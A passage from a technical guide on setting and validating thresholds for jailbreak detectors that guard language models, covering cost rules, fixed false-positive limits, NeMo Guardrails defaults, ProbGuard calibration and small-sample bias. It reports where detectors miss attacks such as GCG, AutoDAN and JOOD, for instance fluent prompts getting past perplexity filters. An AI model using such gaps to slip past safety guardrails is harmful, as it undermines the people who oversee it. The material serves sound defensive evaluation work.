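If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the expected loss per 1,000 prompts is equivalent to 10 false alarms at a threshold of 0.50 and about 130 at 0.645. The estimate for 0.50 is probably too low, since it uses an FPR of zero measured on eight benign prompts, which are too few to predict the FPR on thousands.

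The cost rule gives a single threshold only if the likelihood ratio always rises or always falls as the score increases. First-token confidence on Vicuna 7B doesn't meet this condition because some attacks raise it and others lower it. The rule would therefore probably flag prompts with high or low confidence and allow those in between.

### Fixing the false positive rate with benign prompts

A service may have no reliable estimate of its base rate or costs but know how many false flags it can tolerate. It can then set the threshold from benign prompts alone. If low scores are suspicious, it sorts the n benign scores from lowest to highest and computes

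k = highest acceptable FPR × (n + 1), rounded down

The threshold is the k-th lowest benign score, and the detector flags any prompt that scores strictly below it. If high scores are suspicious, the threshold is the k-th highest benign score, and the detector flags any prompt that scores above it.

The formula works because a new benign prompt from the same source is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when ranked by score with the n old ones. It scores below the k-th lowest old score only if it takes one of the k lowest places. The chance of that is k ÷ (n + 1), which is no more than the chosen limit.

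With the eight benign scores from the example and a limit of 25%, k is 2 (2.25 rounded down) and the threshold is 0.74, which catches three of the four jailbreaks. With a limit of 12.5%, k is 1 and the threshold is 0.52, which catches two. With a limit of 5%, k is 0, so this method can't set a threshold from eight prompts. It needs at least 19 benign prompts for a limit of 5%, 99 for 1%, and 999 for 0.1%.

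These figures are averages over all the benign samples that someone might happen to draw, and one particular sample can give a threshold with a higher FPR. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a limit on how much higher. If the threshold would flag a share q of the benign score distribution in a sample of m prompts, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

FPR on new benign prompts ≤ q + √(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2m))

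For 200 prompts and 95% confidence, the second term is 9.6 percentage points, so a threshold with a measured FPR of 10% is only guaranteed to have a true FPR of at most 19.6%. The real excess is usually much smaller, because the bound holds for any distribution of scores. According to the same work, controlling false positives doesn't bound the share of unsafe prompts that the detector misses.

Setting the threshold from benign prompts alone helps when attacks change quickly, because the threshold doesn't depend on which attacks someone collected. SENTRY sets its threshold this way, at the upper quartile of its benign scores, which allows a very high false positive rate of 25%.

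Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, used a stricter limit for LoD, a detector for models that take images as well as text. LoD scores the model's internal activations instead of its next-token probabilities, but the threshold rule is the same for any score. Here high scores are suspicious. The team ran LoD on about 200 safe questions from a dataset named MOAT and set the threshold at the 90th percentile, so that a tenth of those questions scored above it. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), they applied the same rule to about 100 safe questions from another dataset, MM-Vet2. The thresholds were three to five times as high:

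| Model | Threshold from MOAT | Threshold from MM-Vet2 | Mean score of safe MM-Vet2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 0.075 | 0.253 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.071 | 0.335 | 0.106 |
| CogVLM | 0.041 | 0.207 | 0.080 |

On all three models, the average safe MM-Vet2 prompt scored above the MOAT threshold, so that threshold would flag far more than a tenth of them. On safe prompts from a third dataset, SEED-Bench, the same thresholds flagged only about 1% to 3%, judging by Liang and colleagues' reported F1 scores. A threshold set to flag at most 10% of safe prompts can therefore flag far more or far fewer, depending on the benign prompts that arrive later. Using the higher threshold everywhere would miss some attacks. On LLaVA, some prompts from JOOD, an attack that transforms the input into an unfamiliar form, scored as low as 0.078, and a threshold of 0.253 would miss them.

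The method depends on future benign prompts resembling the sample. When they roughly do, the actual FPR can be close to the target. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds set for an FPR of 5% on training data gave an average FPR of about 6% on test data across seven models.

The error can also be very large. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on one dataset and applied them to another. On a Qwen model, the FPR missed the study's criterion in 9 of 16 configurations and reached 79% in the worst. Recomputing the quantile on the new benign data met the criterion every time, but the FPR was measured on the same prompts used to set the new threshold, so this result doesn't predict the FPR on other prompts.

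Choosing a threshold for a low false positive rate doesn't guarantee that rate on new data. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails that measure text similarity, set a threshold that flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol. With new request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from Luna and 69 of 192 from Sol. It had also reduced detections on Luna to 1 of 19, from 11 of 19 with a looser threshold.

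One remedy is to take the benign sample from the service's own traffic. A few unlabelled jailbreaks in that sample do little harm if the limit is well above the base rate of jailbreaks. For example, if a threshold flags 1% of traffic, and the jailbreaks it catches are 0.1% of traffic, then the benign prompts it flags are the other 0.9%.

### Midpoints and shipped defaults

Some detectors come with a threshold that needs no new data. SelfGrader uses the midpoint of its scale, (number of grades − 1) ÷ 2, which is 50 for the grades 0 to 100, 4.5 for ten grades, and 0.5 for two. A two-token score also has a midpoint of 0.5, where "yes" and "no" are equally probable.

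Zhang and colleagues describe the midpoint, 50, as a neutral level of evidence. They prove that, with enough suitable graded examples in the instructions, the judge's grade is likely to stay within a certain distance of the grade the safety policy would assign. If the policy's grade is further than that from 50, the judge's grade falls on the correct side of the midpoint. The distance includes errors in the example grades and in the judge's learning of the policy. The learning errors grow with the length of the scale, so an error of 0.05 moves a grade by up to 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The proof doesn't include the harm from each kind of mistake or the base rate of jailbreaks, so even perfect grades would give no reason to prefer 50 to 30 or 70 on those grounds.

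A threshold of 0.5 gives false positives and false negatives equal weight if the score is a calibrated probability. If the score isn't calibrated, 0.5 has no such meaning and can be a poor choice even when the score ranks prompts well. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an ensemble of small neural networks whose F1 rose from about 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 to about 0.92 at 0.65. The benchmark had only 50 prompts, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

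NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software library for adding safety checks to language-model applications, has two default thresholds based on perplexity. NVIDIA's documentation page *Jailbreak Protection* gives the origin of both. The perplexities come from GPT-2 Large, an older and much smaller language model.

The first default, 89.79, applies to a prompt's length divided by its perplexity. The library flags prompts with higher values, which are long and predictable. NVIDIA set this threshold to the mean value for a set of jailbreaks from AdvBench, ToxicChat and JailbreakChat. The benign prompts for comparison came from the same sources, plus 1,000 examples from a set of ordinary instructions. On this data, the threshold caught 31.19% of the jailbreaks and flagged 7.44% of the benign prompts, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.62.

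The mean of the jailbreak scores is an odd choice of threshold, because it doesn't target any error rate. A few very high scores pull it up to nearly twice the median of 47.32, so it misses more than two thirds of the jailbreaks. NVIDIA's published quartiles show that a lower threshold would have had a higher balanced accuracy on the same data:

| | Jailbreaks | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 12.90 | 0.46 |
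| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| Upper quartile | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |

At a threshold of 47.32, the detector would catch half of the jailbreaks and flag fewer than a quarter of the benign prompts, so its balanced accuracy would be above 0.625. That isn't a large improvement, and a service that receives few jailbreaks might still prefer the lower FPR at 89.79. It could justify that choice with the cost rule or a fixed-FPR limit.

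The second default, 1845.65, applies to the perplexity of the beginning and end of a prompt, and the library again flags higher values. It is the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts. NVIDIA reports that this threshold catches 49 of the 50 and flags 0.04% of the benign prompts. This reverses the fixed-FPR rule by using attack prompts to set a threshold with a high TPR. By the earlier ranking argument, a new GCG prompt from the same source has a 2 in 51 chance, or about 4%, of scoring below the threshold. The argument doesn't extend to other attacks, especially fluent ones such as AutoDAN.

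NVIDIA warns that both checks are for English and will wrongly flag many more prompts written in other languages or in code. Zhang and colleagues tested another perplexity filter on Llama 3 8B. It let through 62% of GCG prompts and every prompt from five other attack sets, which they blame on thresholds calibrated on external datasets. That may explain the GCG result, but a new threshold would not fix perplexity's weakness against fluent attacks.

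### Using costs to set a threshold on a calibrated probability

If the score is a calibrated probability that a prompt is a jailbreak, the cost rule becomes much simpler. Flagging a prompt with probability p costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm on average, and allowing it costs p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

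*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this formula to Elkan. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048. The detector should then flag a prompt even if it is 95% likely to be harmless. How bad each error is can also vary between prompts, so each prompt can have its own threshold. A service could set a lower threshold for questions about pathogens than for questions about swear words, without training another detector.

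*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out that minimising expected cost requires no search over thresholds when the probabilities are well calibrated. Maximising F1 or the Matthews coefficient does require a search. If the probabilities are poorly calibrated, one can still minimise cost by computing the total cost at each candidate threshold on labelled prompts and choosing the threshold with the lowest.

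The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because a calibrated probability already includes it. A probability calibrated on a set with equally many jailbreaks and benign prompts is therefore wrong for a service where one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak. If the prompts within each class are otherwise similar, you can correct the probability by multiplying its odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. A probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. At the new base rate the odds become 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.009. The detector should allow this prompt because 0.009 is below the threshold of 0.048. It should flag a prompt only if the original probability exceeds 0.98.

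Few guard models can use this rule as they are, since those that Liu and colleagues tested were poorly calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a better-calibrated guard model for text and images, which gives a label without writing out its reasoning. Its calibration error was 4.3 percentage points, and fitting a single temperature reduced it to 1.5. A guard model that reasoned first put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, which left almost no range for choosing a threshold. At an FPR of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

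A score with better probabilities doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* chose a wording of the safety question for each model by negative log-likelihood, which measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answers. On two of the seven models, the chosen wording ranked inputs worse than chance, with AUCs of 0.43 and 0.37 on the training data. It still had the lowest negative log-likelihood because its mistakes were less confident. Anyone selecting a calibrated score should therefore also check the AUC.

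### ProbGuard's estimate of risk

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to estimate, from next-token distributions, the probability that a reply already under way will turn out to be unsafe. In the main tests, the detector uses the first ten decoding steps. Its positive class is unsafe replies, so a jailbreak attempt that the model is about to refuse should get a low score.

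To create the training targets, Huang and colleagues stopped a model a few tokens into its reply and sampled 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens. A separate judge model labelled each one safe or unsafe, and the target was the fraction labelled unsafe.

ProbGuard receives the user's prompt and the 50 most probable tokens at each step. It converts each token into the vector that its own model uses for that text, then averages the vectors, weighting them by the tokens' probabilities. One detector can therefore work with models that have different vocabularies, without access to their internal activations. The largest version is built on Qwen3 8B.

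The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the target. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into ten ranges and compares the average prediction in each range with the average target. Lower is better for both. After ten tokens, the largest version had these results on 1,000 prompts from each of three safety datasets, with the Brier score first and the ECE second:

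| Model generating the reply | PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuard | S-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.014 / 0.025 | 0.022 / 0.026 | 0.056 / 0.054 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.023 / 0.028 | 0.033 / 0.047 | 0.069 / 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.004 / 0.007 | 0.012 / 0.013 | 0.027 / 0.035 |

Huang and colleagues' method averaged 0.029 for the Brier score and 0.037 for ECE. The best of 13 other methods, a version of Qwen3Guard that monitors replies as the model writes them, averaged 0.142 and 0.131. Huang and colleagues claim the best calibration in all nine settings, but in one of them, Llama 3 on S-Eval, a detector named ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE (0.094 compared with 0.099).

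This is a large improvement, though the comparison favours ProbGuard because it was trained on targets from the same judge and sampling method as the test targets, while most of the other methods were trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The judge also makes mistakes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its verdicts matched the dataset's labels 94.3% of the time, and it marked 5.8% of the safe replies as unsafe. ProbGuard's probabilities may therefore be less well calibrated for actual harm than for the judge's verdicts.

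The results are also not precise enough to show that a threshold of 0.048 would work. The average ECE of 0.037 is nearly as large as the threshold. A Brier score of 0.029 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.17 on a single reply, although some of this comes from noise in the targets. With 16 samples, the lowest target above zero is 1/16, or 0.0625, so one target can't distinguish a risk of 1% from a risk of 5%. The model could still learn the difference from many similar prompts. Testing this would require measuring calibration among low-risk replies.

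It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the probabilities. Huang and colleagues also trained a version that used only the generated tokens. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the full version had a lower Brier score than the token-only version for all three models. Its ECE was lower on Llama 3 but slightly higher on Qwen3 and Gemma 2.

For the jailbreak tests, Huang and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, rather than weighing how harmful each kind of error would be. They did this for ProbGuard and the methods they compared it with. On Qwen3 8B, ProbGuard reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 54% to 0.8% on AdvBench requests and from 38% to 0.7% on requests from HarmBench, a similar collection. With Llama Guard 3, the best alternative overall, the rates were 3.7% and 1.2%. These tests contained only attacks, so they don't measure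 how many benign replies ProbGuard would interrupt at the same threshold.

The *ProbGuard* model card includes sample code that stops a reply when the risk reaches 0.5, but presents this value only as an example. It recommends choosing a threshold on validation data and testing the detector in the setting where it will run. According to the card, results depend on the threshold, the model, its tokenizer, the decoding method and the number of tokens read.

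### Which rule to use

The rules differ mainly in the information they need:

| Rule | What it needs | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Highest balanced accuracy | Labelled jailbreak and benign prompts, and a tie-break | Comparing detectors, or when the cost ratio it implies is acceptable |
| Lowest expected cost | Labelled prompts of both kinds, a base rate and a cost ratio | The service can estimate its traffic and the harm from each error |
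| Fixed FPR | Benign prompts that resemble future traffic, and a limit | Attacks change quickly, or the service can handle only so many false flags |
| Fixed TPR | Examples of a particular attack, and a target | A known attack must not get through, and benign prompts score very differently |
| Midpoint of the scale | Only the scale | A starting point before any labelled prompts exist |
| Shipped default | The same scoring model and similar prompts | A temporary setting until the service can measure its own error rates |
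| Costs applied to a probability | A score calibrated for the service's traffic, and a cost ratio | Costs differ between uses or change often |

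## Errors from tuning and testing on too few prompts

Most rules for choosing a threshold rely on error rates measured on a few dozen to a few thousand prompts. Another sample from the same source would give slightly different rates, and often a different threshold. This variation makes any measured balanced accuracy uncertain and makes a threshold look too good on the prompts used to choose it.

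### The standard error at a fixed threshold

Suppose the threshold is already fixed and the test prompts are independent draws from one source. The number of jailbreaks that the detector catches then varies like the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses. For n₁ jailbreak prompts, the variance of the measured TPR is TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ n₁. The same formula gives the variance of the TNR on n₀ benign prompts. The two classes are separate samples, so their variances add, and taking the mean of the two rates halves the standard error:

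standard error of balanced accuracy = ½ × √(TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ n₁ + TNR × (1 − TNR) ÷ n₀)

With a TPR of 0.80 on 50 jailbreaks and a TNR of 0.90 on 950 benign prompts, the variances of the two rates are about 0.0032 and 0.000095, and the standard error of balanced accuracy is about 0.029. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a measured balanced accuracy of 0.85 is compatible with a true value from 0.79 to 0.91.

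The 50 jailbreaks account for 97% of the variance, so collecting more benign prompts hardly helps:

| Jailbreak prompts | Benign prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 0.029 |
| 50 | 9,500 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 950 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.011 |

In Candogan and colleagues' GPT-4 test with only 40 attack prompts, SPD had a balanced accuracy of 0.88 (standard error 0.030) and Self-Defense had 0.78 (standard error 0.039). If the two results were independent, the gap would be about 1.9 standard errors, which suggests that SPD is more accurate but does not establish it. Both defences faced the same prompts, so comparing their decisions prompt by prompt might settle the question.

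Detection rates for a single type of attack are often even less certain. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested detectors that mostly score a model's activations or gradients instead of its next-token probabilities. One of them, MTK, caught 74% of persuasive rewordings on Llama 2, but the test set had only 19 of these prompts, so the standard error is 10 percentage points. The same rate on 500 prompts would have a standard error of 2 points.

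### Why the best threshold looks better on its own tuning set

At each candidate threshold, the measured balanced accuracy is the true value plus a chance error. Choosing the threshold with the highest measured value favours thresholds with positive errors. The error is different on new prompts, so the chosen threshold's measured balanced accuracy is usually lower there.

The effect is clearest for a worthless score, one with the same distribution for jailbreak and benign prompts. Its true Youden's J (TPR minus FPR) is 0 at every threshold. The highest J on a tuning set is the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the jailbreak and benign scores, a standard measure of how far apart two samples are. *Testing the difference between two Kolmogorov–Smirnov values* describes the same equivalence for ROC curves.

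For large samples of a worthless score, the chance that this maximum exceeds a value d is approximately

P(maximum J > d) = exp(−2 × d² × n₁ × n₀ ÷ (n₁ + n₀))

The maximum can't be negative, because a threshold that flags nothing has a J of 0. The mean of a non-negative quantity is the area under the curve of P(maximum J > d) from d = 0 upwards. For this curve, the area is

expected maximum J = ½ × √(π ÷ 2) × √(1 ÷ n₁ + 1 ÷ n₀), or about 0.627 × √(1 ÷ n₁ + 1 ÷ n₀)

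With 50 prompts in each class, the second square root is 0.2 and the expected maximum is 0.125, so a score with no information has an apparent balanced accuracy of 0.56 on average. If the data also determine whether high or low scores are suspicious, the maximum is the two-sided distance. The constant then rises from 0.627 to 0.869 (√(π ÷ 2) × ln 2), and the apparent balanced accuracy rises to 0.59.

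| Jailbreak prompts | Benign prompts | Direction fixed in advance | Direction chosen from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

These large-sample approximations are slightly too high. For 50 prompts per class and a fixed direction, counting every possible ordering of the scores gives an exact expected maximum of 0.116, though the apparent balanced accuracy still rounds to 0.56.

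A single tuning set can be more misleading than the average. By the same formula, about 1 in 20 worthless scores would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.62 or more with 50 prompts per class. Bradley, in a paper on comparing ROC curves, reviews how the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses this distribution to check whether a classifier is better than random. This test does not measure how well a useful score will perform on new prompts, and the best evidence on that comes from medicine.

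### The same procedure in diagnostic medicine

Medical researchers often choose a test's cut-off by maximising J and then report the test's accuracy on the same patients. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) measured the resulting bias and examined ways to reduce it in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*. Several simulation studies, including theirs, found that this practice exaggerates accuracy in small samples. Most of these studies used hypothetical score distributions.

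In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) pooled real patient data from 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression. The questionnaire is scored from 0 to 27, and the best cut-off in the pooled data was 8 or higher, with a sensitivity (TPR) of 80.4% and a specificity (TNR) of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and found the best cut-off in each sample.

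The table shows the average number of percentage points by which accuracy at the sample's own cut-off exceeded accuracy at a cut-off of 8 in the pooled data. The last column is the mean of the other two differences.

| People per sample | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | +3.5 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +2.3 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

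A sample of 100 had only about ten people with depression, which helps explain why most of the error is in sensitivity. When the cut-off was fixed at 8 instead of being chosen separately for each sample, the average error was at most 0.8 points at every sample size. The bias therefore comes from searching for the best cut-off in each sample, and a small test set alone doesn't produce it.

The loss in practice is larger than the table shows, because the table's baseline is the accuracy of the best cut-off for the whole population, and most samples gave a different cut-off. In samples of 100 people, the chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21, and only 45% were between 7 and 9. In samples of 1,000, they ranged from 5 to 11, and 79% were between 7 and 9.

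Levis and colleagues note that researchers often see different best cut-offs in different studies and conclude that different groups of patients need different cut-offs. Here all the samples came from one population, so differences between patient groups can't explain the different cut-offs. It is easy to make the same mistake with jailbreak detectors. If two teams find different best thresholds for the same score, the difference may come only from their small tuning sets.

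A detector needs fewer calibration prompts when its scores for jailbreak and benign prompts are far apart. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) varied the number of calibration prompts for RTV, a detector that uses a model's internal activations. With 20 or more per class, the threshold settled at about 4.5 to 5.2, and RTV caught at least 97% of 164 GCG-based prompts. With ten per class, the threshold rose to 11.03 and RTV caught 79.3%. RTV has to estimate how 15 measurements vary together, and ten prompts per class are too few for that. Twenty may be enough for this attack because many thresholds work almost equally well, but they would probably be far too few for an attack whose scores overlap with those of benign prompts.

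### How many benign prompts a low FPR needs

The standard error formula fails when a detector makes no mistakes on one class, because it then gives that class a variance of zero. An alternative for false positives is to calculate the chance of no false alarms in n independent benign prompts, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true FPR is p. For an FPR of 1% and 300 prompts, this chance is 4.9%, so no false alarms in 300 prompts supports an FPR below about 1% at 95% confidence.

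More generally, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Supporting an FPR below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms, and supporting 0.01% takes about 30,000. Each false alarm increases the number required:

| False alarms | Prompts to support an FPR below 1% | Prompts to support an FPR below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
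| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

Even a good detector may need more than the minimum number of test prompts. One with a true FPR of 0.05% has a 78% chance of at least one false alarm in 3,000 benign prompts. Confirming that the FPR is low also takes more prompts than setting a threshold for it. The fixed-FPR rule can target an average FPR of 0.1% with 999 benign prompts, but a test on 999 benign prompts with no false alarms supports only an upper limit of 0.3%.

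A test with no false alarms shows only that the FPR is probably below some limit, which depends on the number of benign prompts tested. SelfGrader flagged none of 314 maths and coding problems, which supports an FPR below about 1% on such problems. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an FPR of 0.00% in each of four tests of AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. Each test had about 1,000 benign prompts, which supports an FPR below about 0.3%. The two decimal places overstate the precision, since one false alarm would have raised the rate to 0.1%. MULI's nominal FPR of 0.01% on ToxicChat came from no false alarms in 4,721 prompts, which supports an FPR below about 0.06%.

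The same reasoning applies to missed attacks. SPD caught all 25 AutoDAN prompts on GPT-4, which supports a TPR above about 89%.

Small errors in the FPR can have large effects on detection. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that a threshold set for an FPR of 5% on 200 benign prompts can, by chance, give an FPR of about 9% on new prompts from the same source. They also tested MTK on SAA prompts, which combine a harmful request with a fixed template and an optimised suffix. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of them at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Most of the SAA prompts had scores between the thresholds for those two FPRs, so a slightly different benign sample could have changed the result from missing most of them to catching them all.

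### Separate tuning and held-out sets

The simplest remedy is to divide the prompts at random into a tuning set and a held-out set, choose the threshold on the tuning set, and apply it once to the held-out set. The threshold isn't fitted to chance errors in the held-out prompts, so the standard error formula applies to the held-out result.

Splitting the 50 jailbreaks and 950 benign prompts evenly between tuning and testing raises the standard error of the test from 0.029 to about 0.041, and the threshold then depends on 25 jailbreaks. A fixed default threshold avoids this loss of precision because all the prompts can be used for testing.

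Adjusting the threshold after looking at held-out results turns the held-out set into a tuning set. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) did this in *Gate AI*, a company preprint about its own commercial detector. To compare their detector with rivals, they moved its threshold on each dataset until its FPR matched the rival's published FPR, then computed F1 on the same prompts. They say this slightly overstates their F1, and they call a comparison noise if the rival's score falls inside their confidence interval.

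### Nested cross-validation

Many detectors have settings to tune besides the threshold, such as FJD's temperature and instruction or the wording of a judge model's question. Each additional option tried is another chance of a lucky result. The best of ten unrelated, worthless scores tried on 50 prompts per class would have an expected balanced accuracy of about 0.62, compared with 0.56 for a single score. Neighbouring temperatures produce similar rankings, so trying 200 of them inflates the result much less than trying 200 unrelated scores would.

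Nested cross-validation includes all of these choices in the test while still using every prompt. For a detector with a temperature, a wording and a threshold, it works like this:

1. Divide the prompts into five parts, called outer folds.
2. Set one fold aside. Use only the other four to choose the temperature, wording and threshold, with a further split or cross-validation among those four.
3. Apply the chosen settings to the fold set aside and record the decisions.
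4. Repeat for each of the other folds, then compute the TPR and FPR from all the recorded decisions.
5. Run the selection once more on all the prompts to get the settings for actual use.

The result estimates how well the whole selection procedure performs. The final settings from step 5 may differ from those chosen in every fold, so the result doesn't estimate the performance of one particular threshold.

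Goehausen and Sousa used this design on 12,111 prompts from 16 datasets. They set aside 15% of each outer fold's training data and chose the threshold with the highest F1 on it. The five thresholds were 0.65, 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.55. They call this tight clustering, but the range covers almost half the scale. F1 on the outer folds was nevertheless between 98.5% and 98.7%. F1 must therefore change very little with the threshold in this range, which left the best threshold uncertain even though F1 was stable.

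For their headline result, they separated tuning from testing less strictly. They used the combined outer-fold predictions to choose a threshold that limits the FPR to 1%, then reported the rates on those same predictions. The bias is probably small because they chose only one threshold and had so many prompts, but the reported FPR of 1.0% is partly a result of choosing the threshold to meet that limit.

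Random seeds can create the same problem if someone chooses them after seeing results. MTK's published code has one seed per model. The seed determines the reference prompts that MTK compares inputs with, the attack prompts in the test and part of the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the code with about 50 seeds. The published seeds had the highest mean AUC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. They draw no conclusion about why those seeds were chosen, but they recommend reporting results over several draws of the reference prompts.

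### Bootstrap intervals for the threshold

A bootstrap estimates how much the threshold would vary between tuning sets. It draws n₁ jailbreak prompts with replacement from the original n₁, does the same for the benign prompts, and searches for the best threshold again. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the thresholds form an approximate interval.

In the toy tuning set from the threshold search, thresholds of 0.645 and 0.835 tie, but only 0.835 catches one of the four jailbreaks, which scores 0.81. A resample omits that jailbreak with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%, and raising the threshold from 0.645 to 0.835 then catches no more jailbreaks. The resample includes it at least twice with probability 26%, and tuning then usually selects a threshold near 0.835. This one prompt therefore largely determines whether the service flags 12.5% or 37.5% of benign prompts.

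*cutpointr* (2020), which describes a software package for choosing cut-offs, offers the mean of the bootstrapped thresholds as a more stable choice. This works best when the thresholds cluster around one value. In the toy set, they cluster around two values, and a mean of about 0.77 would give a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on the original prompts, lower than either tied threshold gives.

A bootstrap interval for balanced accuracy is still biased by the threshold search if each resample both chooses and tests the threshold. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the prompts on average, and testing the threshold on these omitted prompts gives a fairer estimate. The *cutpointr* package can also run a second bootstrap around the first to validate the whole procedure.

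*Semiparametric Joint Inference for Sensitivity and Specificity at the Youden-Optimal Cut-Off* (2026) warns that bootstrap confidence regions for sensitivity and specificity can be unstable or too wide when samples are small or scores are highly skewed. Resampling a tuning set of 20 jailbreaks can't reveal scores that are missing from it.

### Keeping variants of a prompt together

All of these methods can fail if the prompts are not independent. If a collection contains many disguised versions of the same harmful request, a random split puts some in the tuning set and others in the held-out set. This is a particular problem for SPD, because its SVM scores a new prompt by its similarity to stored training prompts. A simple threshold doesn't store prompts, but similar versions tend to have similar scores, so the held-out set still shares the peculiarities of the tuning set.

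Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) faced an extreme case in *Do Encoders Suffice?* when training classifiers to recognise harmful responses. They ran 9,968 source prompts through combinations of 16 models and several attack techniques, producing 563,216 prompt–response pairs. They put all pairs with the same question in the same fold to prevent a classifier from recognising the question instead of judging the response. They also kept the ratio of harmful to safe examples similar across folds.

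Variants of the same request also make the formula's standard error too small. Suppose 500 jailbreak prompts consist of 50 requests, each disguised in ten ways, and the detector's decisions on two versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the TPR is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as the formula gives, so the 500 prompts estimate the TPR only as precisely as about 91 independent ones would. A bootstrap should resample whole requests, with all their versions, so that its intervals account for this correlation.

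The 500 SAA prompts in MTK's test data all contain the same underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes. Tehabsim and colleagues checked whether this explained MTK's poor detection by building a set with 850 different requests. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.2% of the new set and 11.4% of the original. The single request had not caused the low rate, but nobody could have known that from the original 500 prompts alone.

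Finding all the variants can be hard when prompts come from several collections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) merged two datasets, Gandalf and Mosscap, because they used identical system prompts for password protection. Goehausen and Sousa grouped prompts that shared at least about 80% of their five-character sequences. This catches small edits, but they note that it misses heavy paraphrases, translations and encoded text, which are common ways to disguise a jailbreak. Grouping prompts by the original request, where it is on record, is therefore safer than grouping them by similar text.

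Grouping by both request and disguise is impossible if every request appears in every disguise, because linking all prompts that share either one puts the whole collection in a single group. Grouping by request alone still gives a valid test for new requests in familiar disguises.

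## Testing a threshold on prompts from other sources

A random split tests a detector on new prompts from the same collection. Both halves have the same attack templates, topics, formats and typical lengths, so a threshold that depends on any of these does about equally well on both. Suppose every jailbreak prompt in a collection uses a template of at least 200 words, and every benign prompt is a question of at most 50. A score that only counts words, with a threshold of 100, would have a balanced accuracy of 1 on both the tuning and held-out halves. In real use, it would flag a harmless prompt containing a long contract and miss every jailbreak under 100 words. A larger sample from the same collection would make the accuracy estimate more precise, but no closer to the accuracy in real use.

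SPD, a detector that feeds 250 output probabilities to an SVM, flagged far more benign prompts when they came from a new source. On Vicuna 13B, it flagged about 12% of held-out prompts from AlpacaEval and QNLI, the sources of its benign training prompts. Candogan and colleagues then tested the same detector on 2,000 prompts from CodeXGLUE, a collection of coding tasks, and it flagged 67.6% of them.

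### Measuring threshold loss and ranking loss

The remedy is to tune on one source, set A, and test on another, set B:

1. On one part of set A, choose the threshold, the direction of the comparison and any other settings, such as a temperature.
2. Measure balanced accuracy on the rest of set A.
3. Divide set B into a tuning part and a test part, keeping all versions of a request together.
4. Apply A's threshold, unchanged, to the test part of B.
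5. Find the best threshold on the tuning part of B, with the same direction, and apply it to the test part of B.

The results give two differences:

ranking loss = balanced accuracy on A − balanced accuracy on B at B's own threshold

threshold loss = balanced accuracy on B at B's own threshold − balanced accuracy on B at A's threshold

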